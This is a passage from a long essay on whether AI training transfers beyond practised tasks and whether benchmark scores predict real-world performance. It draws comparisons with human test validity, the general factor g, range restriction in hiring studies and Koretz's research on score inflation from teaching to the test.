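Two tasks can also be further apart for a model than they look to a person. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model to follow directions through city streets using compass commands such as "northeast". They then tested it with commands such as "left" and "slightly right", a change a person would adjust to in a moment. Before training, the model chose the correct command 80.8 percent of the time with the new commands. Supervised fine-tuning with compass commands lowered this to 1.3 percent, while reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8 percent.

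All of the fine-tuning examples used compass words. A model could fit them equally well by learning to find its way or by learning which compass word usually comes next. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a model's outputs much less than fine-tuning did, which may be why the older ability to use "left" and "right" survived reinforcement learning.

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures on puzzles from ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on families of puzzles, using programs that generate endless versions of a puzzle by varying its colours, positions and sizes. The best model solved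 54.4 percent of new puzzles from families it had trained on, but at most 3.5 percent of the original ARC-AGI puzzles. The other two solved 32.8 and 21.1 percent of new puzzles from familiar families, and at most 2.75 and 2 percent of the originals.

The original puzzles may be harder as well as less familiar, so that drop doesn't measure transfer alone. Changing the grid size gives a cleaner test because the rule stays the same. After training on small grids, the best model solved 68.5 percent of small puzzles and 24.3 percent of large ones. A person sees a larger grid as the same picture with more squares, but these models receive the grid as a line of text, in which squares that touch vertically end up further apart as the grid gets wider. Training on large grids carried over better, with 65 percent of large puzzles solved and 51.4 percent of small ones.

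The best model had learned less than even the 54.4 percent suggests. It did well on only about 50 of 191 families and scored close to zero on many others. As training continued, its score on familiar families rose, but its ARC-AGI score fluctuated between 0.25 and 3.5 percent. Nishat and colleagues used only fine-tuning, which also did worst on the street directions, so reinforcement learning might have given better results.

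People's learning can transfer as narrowly as AI training does, as Logan and Klapp found when they changed the letters in their alphabet arithmetic problems (such as A + 2 = C). But unlike AI, most people can recognize a puzzle they know when it appears on a bigger grid.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests but had so little effect on the economy. In his example, a model might fix a bug but introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that companies were choosing reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind, perhaps without meaning to. If what a model learns from those tasks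 transfers little to other work, its test scores will rise much faster than its usefulness.

Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but even more so.

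Sutskever's comparison of a student who practiced programming for 10,000 hours with one who did well after 100 is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems. The second student probably had more talent to start with, and Sutskever himself credits that student with an "it" factor. Nothing in the story suggests that the other 9,900 hours made the first student a worse programmer. The story does show that the same score means less after more preparation, which matters when interpreting benchmark results.

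The claim that training stays narrow has mixed support. Results from the five simulated settings and the puzzle grids fit it, but training on mathematics also improved programming, and training on short coding tasks improved performance on long ones. How models compare with people is harder to check, because none of these experiments gave both the same training. The human standard for noticing connections isn't high either, since most people miss the link between the fortress story and the tumour problem without a hint.

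Sutskever's claim about how much data models need is better supported. A teenager has read a tiny fraction of what a model has and can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever argues that evolution might explain the driving, but that people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. When Patel remarked that models were already better than the average person at both, Sutskever replied that they were still worse at learning. His argument is therefore mainly about how efficiently models learn, and a model could learn inefficiently and still become far more capable than any person.

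### What do the proofs of open problems show?

Within a year, models were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists a May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a September proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and hundreds more solutions that OpenAI released in October. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, made with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative have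 full confidence in the proof.

Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude can't have reproduced one from its training data. Claude's proof is therefore better evidence of transfer than any benchmark whose questions might have leaked. At least within mathematics, it also counts against the idea that heavy training only prepares a model for problems like those it has practised.

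It is less clear how far the model had to go beyond known methods, since a new result can come from combining them. The ideas are hard to trace because Alpöge has not released a readable paper. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that AI proved earlier in the autumn, may be a better case to study because human experts have unpacked that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It is also unclear how much of the work the models did alone. Alpöge is a mathematician who works for Anthropic, and De Toffoli and Duede mention a heated dispute over how much people contributed to the Navier-Stokes proof.

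De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a proof should give people insight, which these proofs do not. That disagreement is about what mathematics is for and doesn't affect whether a model solved a problem new to it.

The proofs also provide little evidence about transfer between subjects. Developers train models heavily on mathematics, so success there is a bit like the memory student's recall of 70 digits, which was extraordinary but didn't show how well the student would recall letters. The proofs don't settle Sutskever's point about efficiency either, because they don't show how much practice the models needed.

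### Which findings about people also hold for models?

For both people and AI models, narrow practice mostly improves performance on similar problems, and varied practice helps more broadly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on one of six subjects or on a mixture of all six, and the mixture gave the best results in every subject. The single subjects differed a lot in how much they improved results in other subjects. Training on tables raised scores on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0.

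Nishat and colleagues increased the number of puzzle families in training from 60 to 193, and their best model's score on the same 50 families rose from 39.3 to 51.6 percent. The larger set also contained more puzzles in total, so variety may not explain the whole gain. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), adding small amounts of unrelated material to a model's training input also improved its performance in other settings. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe a model that learned instructions by acting in a simulated world and then followed new combinations of them perfectly. A model that learned the same language from screenshots did substantially worse.

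Training a model on one thing can make it worse at another, whereas a child who takes up chess doesn't lose the ability to follow instructions. The order in which a model trains on different subjects also matters. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports average scores of 70 percent for the best order and 56 percent for the worst.

Human experience is also a poor guide to which tasks are close together for a model. Learning chess does little for children's school mathematics because the two have too little in common, but models trained on games have improved at mathematics. Models have also failed at larger versions of familiar puzzles. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies sell, and larger models may transfer more. On the present evidence, training transfers well to harder tasks of the same kind, often to neighbouring subjects, and unpredictably beyond that.

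## Does a high score predict other performance for a model as it does for a student?

A test score can predict performance on other tasks even if practising for the test would improve nothing else. Universities and employers rely on such predictions when they select people by score, and psychologists have spent decades checking how accurate they are. They usually measure accuracy by the correlation between scores and later performance. A correlation of 0 means the score doesn't help predict performance, and a correlation of 1 means performance rises exactly in step with the score.

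### Tests for college and for jobs

The College Board's *National SAT Validity Study* covers more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges who took the SAT, the board's own admissions test. Scores predicted college performance about as well as school grades did, and the two together predicted it best. *What is the SAT?*, a guide from FairTest, a group critical of the test, puts the correlation between scores and first-year college grades at .51. FairTest considers that number deceptive, because squaring it shows that scores account for only 26 percent of the variation in grades. Both figures describe the same relationship. If scores and grades follow bell curves, a correlation of .51 means that about 67 of every 100 students with top-half scores will also have top-half grades, compared with 50 if students were picked at random.

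The standard figures for hiring long came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the correlation between general cognitive ability tests and job performance at .51. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered that estimate to .31 and also lowered the estimates for most other selection methods. Much of the change comes from how they handled a problem called range restriction.

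An employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. If it hires on test scores, everyone it hires has scored well, and the small differences between their scores predict little about their performance, even if the test was good at separating strong applicants from weak ones. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. This requires knowing how much more widely scores vary among applicants than among employees, which few studies report. Reviewers had been applying the average from the studies that did report it to all the others.

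Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, think this went wrong because the average came from studies that tested applicants and measured their performance later, whereas in about 80 percent of studies researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had almost never used the test in question to hire those people, so their scores probably varied nearly as much as applicants' scores, and a large adjustment would exaggerate the correlation.

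| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Top-half scorers who become top-half performers, on the revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 63% |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness | .31 | .21 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | 52% |

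*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects that nobody has shown the restriction to be small in studies of existing employees, because those studies contain no data on applicants. It cites evidence that employees' scores on cognitive tests spread only about 70 percent as widely as applicants' scores. With that difference in spread, the simplest standard formula converts a correlation of .31 among employees to about .42 among all applicants. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists.

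Oh and colleagues propose filling the gap with national figures for the spread of applicants' scores, reduced somewhat because applicants for any one job are more alike. The correction depends heavily on the size of that reduction, since Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, found that using national figures in place of recent local ones had led to overcorrection. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which used data from this century, found a still lower average of .22. The debate continues in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues' *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), which Oh co-wrote.

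All of these estimates are above zero, so the dispute is about how much a score helps. The correlations also vary a good deal between settings. By Sackett's figures, the correlation for cognitive tests is below .13 in about one setting in ten. Employers who combine methods are less affected, since the average correlation across every combination of up to five common methods fell only from .51 to .47.

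### Why a narrow test can forecast broad performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. If arithmetic and vocabulary scores each correlate at .7 with *g* and share nothing else, they will correlate at .7 × .7, or .49, with each other. An employer who knows only an applicant's vocabulary score can make a fair guess at the arithmetic score, and a weaker one at how quickly the applicant will learn to use a stock-control system.

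Much of the predictive power of ability tests seems to come from this general factor, *g*. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* describes two earlier analyses, one using the test battery that the American armed forces give to recruits. In both, *g* accounted for much of the tests' ability to predict grades. Mathematical knowledge added to the prediction in both analyses, but other specific abilities often added nothing.

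Psychologists disagree about what produces *g*, but an employer can use a test score to predict job performance without knowing the cause. The prediction works as long as the applicant resembles the people in whom researchers found the pattern. It would fail for Ana, the pupil who memorised the word list before her vocabulary test, because her score is no longer related to her other abilities in the usual way.

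### The general factor in models

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then apply factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities, or factors, that could account for the correlations between the columns. With a single factor, the method treats each score as

score = loading × factor + error

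Each model has one value for the factor, and each benchmark has one loading, which measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with the factor. When one factor has high loadings on almost every benchmark, researchers call it a general factor.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies of how models' scores on different tasks correlate. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of .56 between tasks across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac found .73 across 591 models, and a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks on a public leaderboard and found an average correlation of .64, with one factor accounting for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared.

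These correlations look much stronger than the .31 between cognitive tests and job performance, but they relate one test to another. Tests share features that jobs lack, such as short questions with known answers.

A strong general factor also makes it harder to claim that a benchmark measures anything specific. If a benchmark measures mathematical ability, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other mathematics benchmarks than with scores on history benchmarks. If all pairs of benchmarks correlate equally, the scores may reflect only some overall quality of the model. Some of Kearns's tasks showed the expected pattern. Scores on two tasks that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects had a correlation of .93, while scores on judging statements about sport and working out who is lying had a correlation of only .11.

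Model size explains part of the general factor. The number of weights accounted for about 47 percent of the differences between models on Kearns's main factor, and removing the effect of size reduced the average correlation between tasks from .64 to .48. Models also differ in other ways that affect many tasks at once, such as the amount and quality of their training data. Developers copy each other's methods, so newer models tend to be better at most things. Similarly, arithmetic and vocabulary scores will correlate strongly across all the children in a school aged six to sixteen, mostly because older children do better at both. The correlation will be weaker among the ten-year-olds alone.

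Kearns proposed a statistical model that treats an AI model's size as a cause of its ability. In it, the dominant factor split into two factors of similar importance, with 41 and 36 percent of the shared variation. Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for the way they level off near chance and near 100 percent. This rescaling, rather than the inclusion of size, may explain most of the split, because the rescaled scores gave almost the same result without size in the statistical model. Whether one general factor appears to dominate therefore depends partly on such statistical choices.

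Shared variation is useful for forecasting, whatever its source. Kearns hid one task at a time, fitted a prediction using the 80 percent of models that scored lowest on that task, and predicted the scores of the rest. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Summarising the other tasks with an existing method reduced this to 1.47, and Kearns's own method reduced it to 1.16, though the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Results on other tasks therefore predicted the scores of stronger models much better than size alone did.

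The research organisation Epoch AI uses the variation that many benchmarks share to combine them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress at that pace, but a law firm can't tell from it which of the two models is better at contracts.

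Forecasts of this kind are least reliable for a model whose developer has prepared it for one test. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 20 points. Among models in general, one that scores 20 points higher than another in mathematics might also score 15 points higher in law, because models that are better at mathematics are usually larger and have trained on more text. The fine-tuned model is no larger and has not trained on new text about law, so there is no reason to expect its law score to rise by 15 points. Its other scores may even fall, as they did for the models that Huan and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics.

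### From one benchmark to another task

A general factor across many models doesn't guarantee that a particular benchmark predicts a particular task. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They gave 23 open models four well-known commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks that seem to need the same abilities, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and keeping track of what someone wrongly believes.

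Scores on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, correlated strongly (.88) with scores on the task about false beliefs. The benchmarks also tended to predict scores on TRIP, a task about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. For four of the other tasks, no positive correlation was clearly stronger than chance would produce, and for one, understanding what a speaker implies, some correlations were negative.

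When Gevers and Daelemans then adjusted for model size, model family and scores on three benchmarks that have little to do with common sense, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. With only 23 models and so many adjustments, even a real relationship could have failed to reach significance. They therefore also tried predicting the results of each model family from the other five. For false beliefs, size and the control benchmarks predicted scores less accurately than guessing the average for every model. With commonsense scores added, the predictions accounted for 48 percent of the differences between models. For TRIP, the figure rose from 4 to 45 percent. No combination of scores predicted performance on sarcasm or on a task about speakers' emotions.

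Benchmark rankings were a poor guide to the best models for a task. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task, dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on either. If two lists have one model in common, the result is 1 in 5, or .2. The average never exceeded .25, while random lists would give about .08. Models moved by six places on average between a benchmark ranking and a task ranking, compared with seven or eight if the task ranking were random.

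Some of this disagreement is noise, since one task had only 31 questions and another 60, too few to rank 23 models reliably. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. But range restriction is likely to cause the same problem for current models. A benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones very well and still be a poor guide to the order of the best three, and buyers mostly choose among the best few.

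Overall, benchmark scores were less closely related to performance on tasks from the same area, such as social reasoning, than to performance on tasks from different areas. Gevers and Daelemans also tried corrected versions of the four benchmarks, with faulty questions removed or reworded, but these predicted performance on the tasks no better than the originals did.

A more detailed description of a model's abilities might predict its other performance better than a single score does. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 3,811 models to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks to estimate each model's mastery of 100 skills, such as using the quadratic formula or keeping to a word count. On questions from those benchmarks that were left out of the training data, the scores predicted from these skill profiles had a correlation of .989 with the actual scores across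 models.

They then retrained the system without two of the benchmarks, MuSR and IFEval. On questions from those two, it was no better than chance at predicting which models would answer correctly. MuSR consists of long reasoning problems similar to some that remained in the training data. When Arda and colleagues used the profiles to choose a model for each MuSR question, the chosen models got 47.0 percent right, about the same as always using the model with the best training scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as including a certain word twice. On its questions, the chosen models got 41.0 percent right, less than the 43.7 percent for models picked at random. Skills missing from the training explain only part of this failure, since 77 percent of the IFEval questions involved only skills the training had covered.

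On those same IFEval questions, the model with the best training scores got 73.1 percent right. Simply assuming that a model that is strong overall will do well on something new worked far better here than forecasting from detailed knowledge of its strengths. This is only one model on one benchmark, but it fits the rest of the evidence, which shows that a model's general level carries over to new tests more reliably than its pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

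### Can a human exam measure a model?

Developers often report how their models do on exams written for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should stop doing this. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their argument rests on measurement invariance. A test has this property if two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each result, whatever group they belong to. An arithmetic test made of word problems lacks it, because pupils who are still learning the language score lower than classmates who are no better at multiplication. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the score on each question is

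score = starting level + loading × trait + noise

Researchers estimate the starting level and the loading separately for each group. If either differs between groups, the question works differently in each, and equal totals can mean different things. Test publishers run such checks for men and women, or for native and non-native speakers. Sühr and colleagues point out that people who give models exams or personality questionnaires usually skip these checks.

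A bar exam leaves out things that almost any human candidate can be relied on to get right, as Ackerman's argument would suggest. A model may know enough law to pass and still make up court cases. A federal judge in Wyoming has sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that came from AI.

Still, a test can be validated afresh for models, as Sühr and colleagues accept. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. The claim that a model is a better lawyer than 90 percent of candidates requires evidence that the exam measures the same thing in models and people. To show that models with higher exam scores make fewer mistakes in contracts, it is enough to compare scores and mistakes across a range of models, even though the exam was written for people and whether or not models have legal ability in the human sense.

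Methods from human testing can also work on models once researchers have fitted them to data from models. In adaptive testing, a computer chooses each question based on the previous answers, which limits the time spent on questions that are far too easy or too hard. Arda and colleagues tried it on 200 models whose data they had not used to fit their system. After 20 adaptively chosen questions, their estimates of the models' benchmark scores were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, the same as after 100 random questions. The error was 9.5 points when they asked no questions and assumed that every model was typical.

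It is hard to decide which population of models to validate a test on. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of very few originals. Their scores are therefore not independent, just as the scores of 4,500 people from a dozen families would not be. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a leaderboard and kept only 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. The population also changes quickly, and it is selective because companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. It is also doubtful that a test measures the same thing in each model (invariance) when developers have fine-tuned the models to different degrees on different data. Sühr and colleagues also cite evidence that rankings stay stable from one test to another only when the models have trained on the same data. The results of a validation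 study on last year's models may therefore not hold for a model trained in a new way.

### Effort, instructions and repeated testing

Examiners assume that students are trying. When the result doesn't matter to a student, a low score may only show that the student was bored. Models don't get bored, but their scores depend heavily on what the testers do, such as how they word the question, whether they give worked examples, which tools they provide and how long they let the model reason. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a model's low score may only reflect poor elicitation, just as a student's may only reflect a lack of effort.

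The set-up of a test can have a large effect on a model's score. Differences in set-up probably explain why two research teams got such different planning scores for the same untrained Qwen model. Kearns cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, altered scores drastically. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with a particular set-up. It will overestimate the model's performance for customers if the testers wrote better instructions than customers do, and underestimate it if customers have better tools.

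Testers can also partly remove differences in preparation. Students who take the same exam have usually taken broadly similar courses, but models may have had very different amounts of practice at a type of question. Researchers can fine-tune all the models on the task before comparing them, which is like putting every student through the same course.

Repeated testing spoils most human tests, because people remember the questions. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from the previous attempt unless the testers give it a record, so researchers can run cleaner experiments on it than psychologists can on a person. They can ask the same question a thousand times to see how often the model gets it right, or change only the order of the answers to see whether that matters.

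Repeated testing also makes it easy to select lucky results. Suppose a developer tries twenty equally good versions of a model on a benchmark where chance typically moves a score by two points. If the developer publishes only the best result, it will be nearly four points too high on average. A student who could sit an exam twenty times and submit only the best paper would have the same advantage.

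High scores predict other performance for both models and students, but for different reasons. A student's score is modestly predictive because people's abilities tend to be correlated, a pattern that has held for over a century and will probably hold for the next applicant. Correlations between models' scores can be much higher, but they depend on developers improving many abilities together, and a developer can break the correlation by training for one test. Models' scores are reasonable evidence that a new generation will be better than the last at most things, but much weaker evidence about which of several leading models will do best at a particular job. To find that out, a buyer needs to test the models on the job itself.

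## What happens to scores when schools teach to the test?

A test can become a worse guide to other performance once people teach to it. E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardised achievement tests, warned of this in 1951, in a passage quoted in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015). He expected rewards and penalties for scores to make the test itself the goal of teaching, so that scores would correlate less with the abilities schools cared about. Pressure on American schools to raise scores was mild then but grew from the 1970s. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required states to test reading and mathematics every year and to impose sanctions on schools whose scores stayed low.

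### How can scores rise faster than learning?

Daniel Koretz, a Harvard specialist in educational measurement, has studied how teachers respond to this pressure. They may give more lessons, work harder or find better methods, and their pupils then learn more. A few cheat. Many move lesson time towards the topics the test usually covers, which Koretz calls reallocation, or prepare pupils for incidental features of its questions, which he calls coaching. Both practices can inflate scores without any dishonesty.

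Suppose a course covers 1,000 equally important skills, and the final test has 50 questions, each on a different skill. Thirty questions cover the same skills every year, and the other 20 cover skills drawn at random from the rest. A student who knows half the skills, including 15 of the recurring 30, will score about 50 percent. The teacher notices the recurring skills in past tests and teaches all 30, so the student learns the 15 they were missing. The student now gets the 30 recurring questions right and about 10 of the other 20, for a score of about 80 percent. But the student's knowledge of the course has only risen from 500 skills to 515, or from 50 percent to 51.5 percent.

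This teacher has not seen the coming test, unlike the teacher who drilled a class on the 50 words of a vocabulary test, and the student has really learned 15 skills. Learning 15 skills picked at random would have added as much knowledge, but the score would have been only about 51.5 percent. In a 2008 interview with the blogger Eduwonkette, *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, Koretz compared a test to an opinion poll. A campaign that knew which voters a pollster was going to call could win over those few and look far more popular than it was.

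Coaching can be worse than reallocation, because a right answer may not show that the pupil has the skill being tested. Koretz describes a test-preparation book that told pupils to memorise the most common sets of whole-number side lengths for right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. They could then answer some questions on Pythagoras' theorem without knowing the theorem. In New York, four of the five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation showed four numbers, such as 3.2 × 10⁵, and asked which was largest. A pupil who had no idea what an exponent is could get these right by picking the number with the largest raised figure or, in a tie, the one with the largest figure at the front.

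The table shows what would happen to the same student's average score on three tests. A parallel form has the same format, content plan and difficulty as the original test but different questions, so here it covers the same 30 recurring skills. The audit test, which nobody has prepared for, covers 50 skills drawn at random from all 1,000.

| What the teacher adds | Skills known | Usual test | Parallel form | Audit test |
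|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 new skills picked at random | 515 | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| The 30 recurring skills | 515 | 80% | 80% | 51.5% |
| Tricks for answering the 30 recurring questions | 500 | 80% | 80%, if the tricks still work | 50% |

Lessons on recurring topics also take time away from other lessons. A multiple-choice test mostly rewards separate facts and skills, so the American Federation of Teachers expects reallocation to reduce the time for longer and more complex problems. Teachers don't always make this choice, since district and state officials often design teaching schedules and practice materials around what the test covers.

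Cheating can raise scores without any teaching. Education Week (2016) describes a study that followed more than 50,000 pupils after a scandal in which educators had changed answers. In the first year after the cheating came to light, English and mathematics scores fell significantly among pupils with ten or more changed answers. Mathematics scores recovered the following year, but English scores stayed low. Some of the fall may have been a return to the pupils' true level, but the false scores may also have hidden their need for extra help. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* recommends outside monitors, independent markers or controlled retests to guard against cheating.

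### Why are the questions so predictable?

Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz examined several years of state mathematics tests. Over three years, New York's eighth-grade tests covered only 58 percent of the state's standards, the official list of what pupils should learn, compared with 90 percent in Massachusetts. One New York algebra standard, on the angles that intersecting lines make, came up six times in four years, while another, on representing numerical information in different ways, never came up.

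The questions on a single standard could also be very similar. New York asked 12 questions in five years about applying percentages to things like tax, interest and sale prices. Eleven gave an amount and a percentage, and asked for either that percentage of the amount or the new total. The other asked pupils to work out a percentage change.

Test writers have practical reasons to write similar questions each year. Adapting an old question costs less than inventing a new one, and unfamiliar questions can bring protests from teachers and parents. Similar questions also make it easier to compare scores from year to year. But reallocation and coaching distort that comparison, so even a precisely measured gain may be misleading.

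If pupils were getting better at mathematics in general, their scores should rise about equally on predictable and unpredictable material. Koretz cites a 2014 study by Jennings and Bearak that found larger gains on questions about material that had carried a lot of weight in earlier years' tests. This fits the idea that teachers use past papers to decide what to emphasise. The finding doesn't show how much of the gain was score inflation, because test writers may give more weight to important topics, which teachers would stress anyway.

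Policymakers have often hoped to prevent inflation by aligning tests with the official standards. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that this isn't enough. The standards could include all 1,000 skills in the worked example, not just the 30 that recur. A critic named Carey objected that pupils do worse on national tests simply because those tests follow different standards from the state's (Education Week, 2008). Koretz answered in 2015 by imagining an employer near Washington, D.C., who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the city. The three places had different standards, but the employer needs the same mathematics from everyone.

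### Giving an old test again

Koretz and three colleagues looked for score inflation in a large, poor urban school district, which allowed the study on condition of anonymity. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. Scores were in grade equivalents, in which 4.3 is the typical score of a pupil three months into fourth grade. The district tested third-graders in spring, when the national average was 3.7.

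In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of the old test and 3.7 in the first year of the new one. Part of the drop occurred because the new test used a more recent national comparison group, which set a higher standard. By 1990 the median had risen to 4.3, and the district appeared to have recovered.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) then gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. After adjusting for the different comparison groups, they found that the median school scored 3.7, about six academic months below its result on the district's current test. Five schools scored at least a year lower on the old test, and the worst scored more than three years lower. Only five scored higher on it, by about three months at most. The schools' ethnic make-up had barely changed on average, so it couldn't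 explain the overall decline.

Pupils might have done badly on the old test because it didn't count and they saw no reason to try. To check, the researchers gave some pupils a parallel form of the current test, which didn't count either. Those pupils scored almost exactly what they had scored on the official test, which suggests that low effort was not the main reason for the poor scores on the old test.

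Other pupils took a test that the researchers wrote to cover the same content as the district's test and curriculum, but in a different format. Some questions required written answers, and some multiple-choice questions had more than one right answer. These questions were likely to be harder for anyone, so the researchers first used results from pupils in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. The table shows how much lower pupils scored on each extra test than on the district's own.

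| Extra test | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of the current test | No difference in percentile, 1 month lower | 2 percentile points and 1 month lower |
| Old test | 16 percentile points and 7 months lower | 4 percentile points lower, same grade equivalent |
| Same content, different format | 15 percentile points and 7 months lower | 7 percentile points and 3 months lower |

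The district would have concluded from the parallel form that its mathematics gains were sound. A parallel form can show whether pupils have memorised particular questions, because it uses new ones. It is much less useful for detecting reallocation and coaching, because it keeps the topics and style that teachers prepared for. Detecting those requires a second test that covers the same domain in a different way.

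The evidence for reading was weaker. In 1990, the median school did about as well on the old reading test as on the current one, although its score on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986. The study was preliminary and covered one grade in one district. Still, scores dropped by about the same amount on both mathematics tests that differed from the familiar one, and separate groups of pupils took the two tests.

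### The Texas miracle

The pass rate on the Texas tenth-grade mathematics test rose from 57 percent in 1994 to 78 percent in 2000. Scores improved so much across the state's tests that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that has no consequences for schools. Each pupil in the sample answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than one that everyone takes in full.

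Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by .31 to .49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group. Gains of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 62nd and the 69th. On the national test, the state's white pupils gained .13 standard deviations and its other pupils gained .15, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th or 56th. Reading scores on the national test rose by about as much across the country.

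Fourth-grade mathematics was an exception. Texas's scores on the national test rose by .25 to .43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than the country's as a whole, so some of the improvement that Texas reported in mathematics was real. Its gains on the state test over an overlapping four-year period were much larger, however.

The results of the two tests differed even more on the gap between black and white pupils. On the state test, the gap shrank substantially, and by 1998 it was about half as large as on the national test, where it had grown slightly. Teachers in low-scoring schools reported more test preparation, which may explain the difference. Another possibility is that some white pupils were already near the top of the state test and had little room to improve.

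Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' state mathematics scores correlated at .46 with their scores on another mathematics test, but the correlation between school averages was only .02. School averages on the three other tests correlated with one another at .71 or more, so the problem seemed to lie with the state test. If some schools inflate their scores much more than others, a test can still roughly rank pupils but be almost useless for ranking schools. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from these 20 schools, which were not typical of Texas.

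It was also unclear why the state and national gains differed. The tests differed in content, and low effort can reduce scores on a test without consequences. But if pupils made equally little effort on the national test in both years, the measured gain would still be about right. Klein and colleagues thought narrow preparation was a plausible explanation. Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's questions were very similar. Other states had comparable results, including Kentucky, whose test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks.

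### Is lax security the real cause?

An article in the Nonpartisan Education Review disputes much of Koretz's account but accepts that score inflation is real. The main disagreement is over its cause. Richard Phelps has argued for years that researchers blame pressure to raise scores when the cause is poor test security.

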